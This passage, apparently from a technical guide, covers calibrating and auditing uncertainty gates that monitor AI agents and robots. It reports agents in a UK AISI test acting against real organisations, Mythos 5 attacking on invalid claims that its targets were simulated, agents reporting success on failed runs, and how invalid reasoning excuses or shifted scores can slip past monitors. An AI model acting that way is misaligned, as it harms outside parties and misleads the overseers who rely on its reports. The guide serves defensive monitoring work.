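An alarm is useful only if the response to it improves the outcome. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state throughout each run and restarted from those points many times. In one setting, 66 runs failed. Only 14 of them had a saved point from which the robot had an estimated success chance of at least 50% if it simply continued. That number rose to 34 when the robot first followed a fixed recovery routine, in which it paused, sometimes let go of the object, and backed away. The same routine made recovery less likely in some other settings.

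They then calculated how many false alarms the arm-movement monitor could afford if every alarm made the robot start again. They counted the cost of a reset as 1 and the time for a typical successful run as 0.1. For 1,000 runs, their figures work out as follows:

- About 137 runs fail. The monitor catches 121 of them, on average at step 133 of 220.
- Stopping those runs early saves time worth about 10.8 resets in total.
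- Each false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to reset and make a new attempt that could also fail.
- The monitor can therefore afford about nine false alarms among the 863 successful runs, a rate of 1.0%.

The monitor's target false alarm rate was 5%, but its actual rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms, so ignoring it would have been better than acting on it. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false alarm rate were no higher than 2.0–3.3% in the two main settings.

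These limits are strict because every failure in the test was a timeout, so catching one saved only time. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm prevented that damage, the acceptable rate in the example would rise from 1.0% to about 11%. An operator would need to repeat this calculation with the actual losses from failures and interruptions.

### New tasks, tools, instructions and models

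A conformal threshold reliably limits false alarms only while new good actions resemble the calibration actions. Suppose an operator calibrates a gate on 99 good file operations so that it flags at most 5% of them, which gives a threshold of 0.30. The agent then gets access to a payment system. Its good payment commands score higher because they contain unfamiliar account numbers, and in a test only 140 of 200 score 0.30 or less, so the gate flags 30% of them instead of 5%. If payments make up a fifth of all good actions, the overall false alarm rate doubles to 10%.

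Suppose instead that a model update lowers every score by 0.10. The gate now raises fewer false alarms and seems to have improved, but a bad command that used to score 0.38 now scores 0.28 and runs.

The operator should therefore keep the threshold fixed and change one thing at a time: the kind of task, the tools, the wording of the request, the length of the history or the model version. Length alone can make a score fail, as it did with Google's mean linear probe. The operator should then test combinations of changes, since a new tool often comes with new instructions.

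Robot failure detectors have badly missed their target false alarm rates on new tasks. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues trained a detector modelled on SAFE, which reads a robot model's activations, and set its threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. On held-out tasks, the rate averaged 26.5%, although the detector still ranked failures well.

Calibrating on such changes is one way to prepare for them. A contrast set is a set of slightly altered versions of a familiar task that keep the same goal. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) used contrast sets to improve SAFE. For "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl", they might put a plush toy on the table or change the instruction to "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". They ran the robot again under each new condition, because the change could affect both its movements and whether it succeeded. They then added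 these runs to the data used to train the probe, set its threshold, or both.

The table gives F1 scores on tests with larger changes, including new objects and lighting. Each is an average over target false alarm rates from 10% to 90%.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Contrast runs for threshold only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
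| Contrast runs for training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Contrast runs for both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Flagging every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Most of the gain in F1 came from training the probe on contrast sets. But on the real robot with π0, every detector did worse than flagging every run. Flagging everything gets a high F1 score when failures are common, and more than half of those test runs failed. The average also includes results at many false alarm rates that no operator would accept. These results support adding contrast sets to SAFE, but they don't show that the improved detector is ready to control a robot.

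Rajaprakash and colleagues note that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee, because the robot may meet changes that the contrast sets didn't include. A fair test should therefore include kinds of change that the team left out of both training and calibration. For a language-model agent, the team might calibrate on reworded requests and irrelevant files, then test on a tool the agent has never used.

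### Rare actions that can't be undone

A low average miss rate can hide a high one for the most dangerous actions. In this invented test, the gate looks acceptable overall:

| Bad actions | Number in test | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a wrong edit | 180 | 18 | 10% |
| Irreversible, such as a deletion or payment | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 30 | 15% |

The operator should report the two groups separately and collect many more irreversible cases than would occur naturally. Even if the gate had caught all 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The operator would need 299 cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. A simulated environment is the obvious place to collect these cases. To estimate the overall miss rate in normal use, the operator can then weight each group's miss rate by how often that group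 occurs.

The groups also need different thresholds because their errors have different costs. Lin and colleagues express this as the advantage of intervening:

A = expected value if the gate intervenes − expected value if the agent continues

Suppose two actions have the same uncertainty score, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. A review costs $1 and always catches the error. If the first action could open the wrong file and waste 10 cents' worth of time, the expected loss is 1 cent and the review isn't worth it. If the second could send an email to the wrong client and cost $5,000, the expected loss is $500 and the review is worth it.

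### Harmful actions without hesitation

A test set can easily leave out the mistakes that an uncertainty gate is most likely to miss. If reviewers label only the actions the gate flagged, every bad action in their data has a high uncertainty score. A test on that data would find no misses, however many confident mistakes got through. The team therefore has to find bad actions another way, such as by checking the final state of the system, and then look at how the gate scored them.

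Confident mistakes are common. In the ALFWorld runs, the average stated confidence in the first wrong step was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama. These steps came early, about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's. The agents recovered from the mistake in about 60% of these runs but completed the task in 10% or fewer, largely because they had used up too many steps.

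Agents also don't reliably report failure at the end of a run. In the desktop tests by Kumar and colleagues, 64 of the 71 failed runs ended with the agent reporting success, and the agent never used its option to declare failure. Their alarm worked poorly on failures that happened quickly and without visible signs of difficulty. An operator should test these quick failures separately, because averaging them with long runs that show such signs would make the alarm look better at catching them than it is.

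Deliberately harmful actions need their own tests. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

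*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the behaviour in simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

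The investigation didn't test uncertainty scores, but it suggests two checks to try. Asking separately whether an action would harm real people might catch cases that the agent's own hesitation wouldn't. A check that reads the agent's reasoning might do worse, because it could accept the same invalid excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such excuses could make monitoring harder.

The harmful actions also clustered. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, so ending each run at the first one would have prevented the other eight. A test should measure both how often the gate catches the first harmful action and how many more the agent takes if the gate misses it.

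An uncertainty score may fail most of these tests. The operator should run them on the complete gate and record which part stopped each action. If the permission rules catch all the deletions and the score catches none, it would be a serious mistake to loosen those rules because the gate as a whole passed.

### Monitoring after release

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on the incident at AISI and similar ones elsewhere: "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored." AISI contained its incident within about an hour, but only after someone discovered it.

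A gate that flags 1% of 10,000 daily actions should raise about 100 flags a day. If flags were independent, a normal day would have between 80 and 120. Because flags cluster, the operator should base the expected range on several weeks of past counts and track each tool and type of action separately. A sudden drop needs investigating as much as a rise, since a model update may have lowered the uncertainty scores of bad actions.

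Reviewers also need to record which flags were correct. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), 39% to 58% of the runs that safety monitors flagged were safe. Correct and false alarms often had similar scores, so reviewing only the highest-scoring flags wouldn't reliably avoid the false ones.

**Audits of passed actions.** The number of flags says nothing about what the gate missed. To estimate that, someone has to check a random sample of the actions it let through, with more checks where an error would be worse. Here is an invented week:

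| Passed actions | Number | Audited | Bad ones found | Estimated bad ones in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 10 |
| Reversible, score just below threshold | 20,000 | 500 | 3 | 120 |
| Reversible, low score | 975,000 | 1,000 | 0 | anywhere from 0 to about 2,900 |

At one minute each, these audits take about 42 hours, roughly one person's working week. The last row shows that a sample with no mistakes is weak evidence about a very large group. Some low-scoring actions still need to be audited, because they will include confident mistakes.

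An audit also needs complete records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This larger search found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

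**Delay at peak load.** A second check can be fast on average and very slow when many actions arrive together. For a single checker with randomly timed arrivals and variable checking times, a standard approximation is

average delay = time per check / (1 − share of time the checker is busy)

With a two-second check, the average delay is 4 seconds when the checker is busy 50% of the time, 10 seconds at 80% and 40 seconds at 95%. Before release, the operator should replay the busiest hour with several times the usual share of escalations, which unfamiliar tasks might cause, and record the longest 1% of delays. In the same test, the operator should switch off the estimator and the second check, one at a time, to confirm that the gate holds irreversible actions instead of letting them run.

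**Recalibration.** The operator should decide in advance what will trigger a new calibration:

- a change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the software that runs it;
- an alarm rate outside its normal range for several days, in either direction;
- an audit that puts the miss rate for any important group above its limit;
- a new kind of task that makes up more than a set share of the work, say 5%.

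If rescoring the stored good and bad actions shows that the estimator now separates them less well, a new threshold won't be enough and the estimator needs retraining or replacing. Adaptive conformal inference could handle smaller shifts where feedback on each action comes quickly. Until there are enough new calibration cases, the safest course is to send every irreversible action to the second check, whatever its score.
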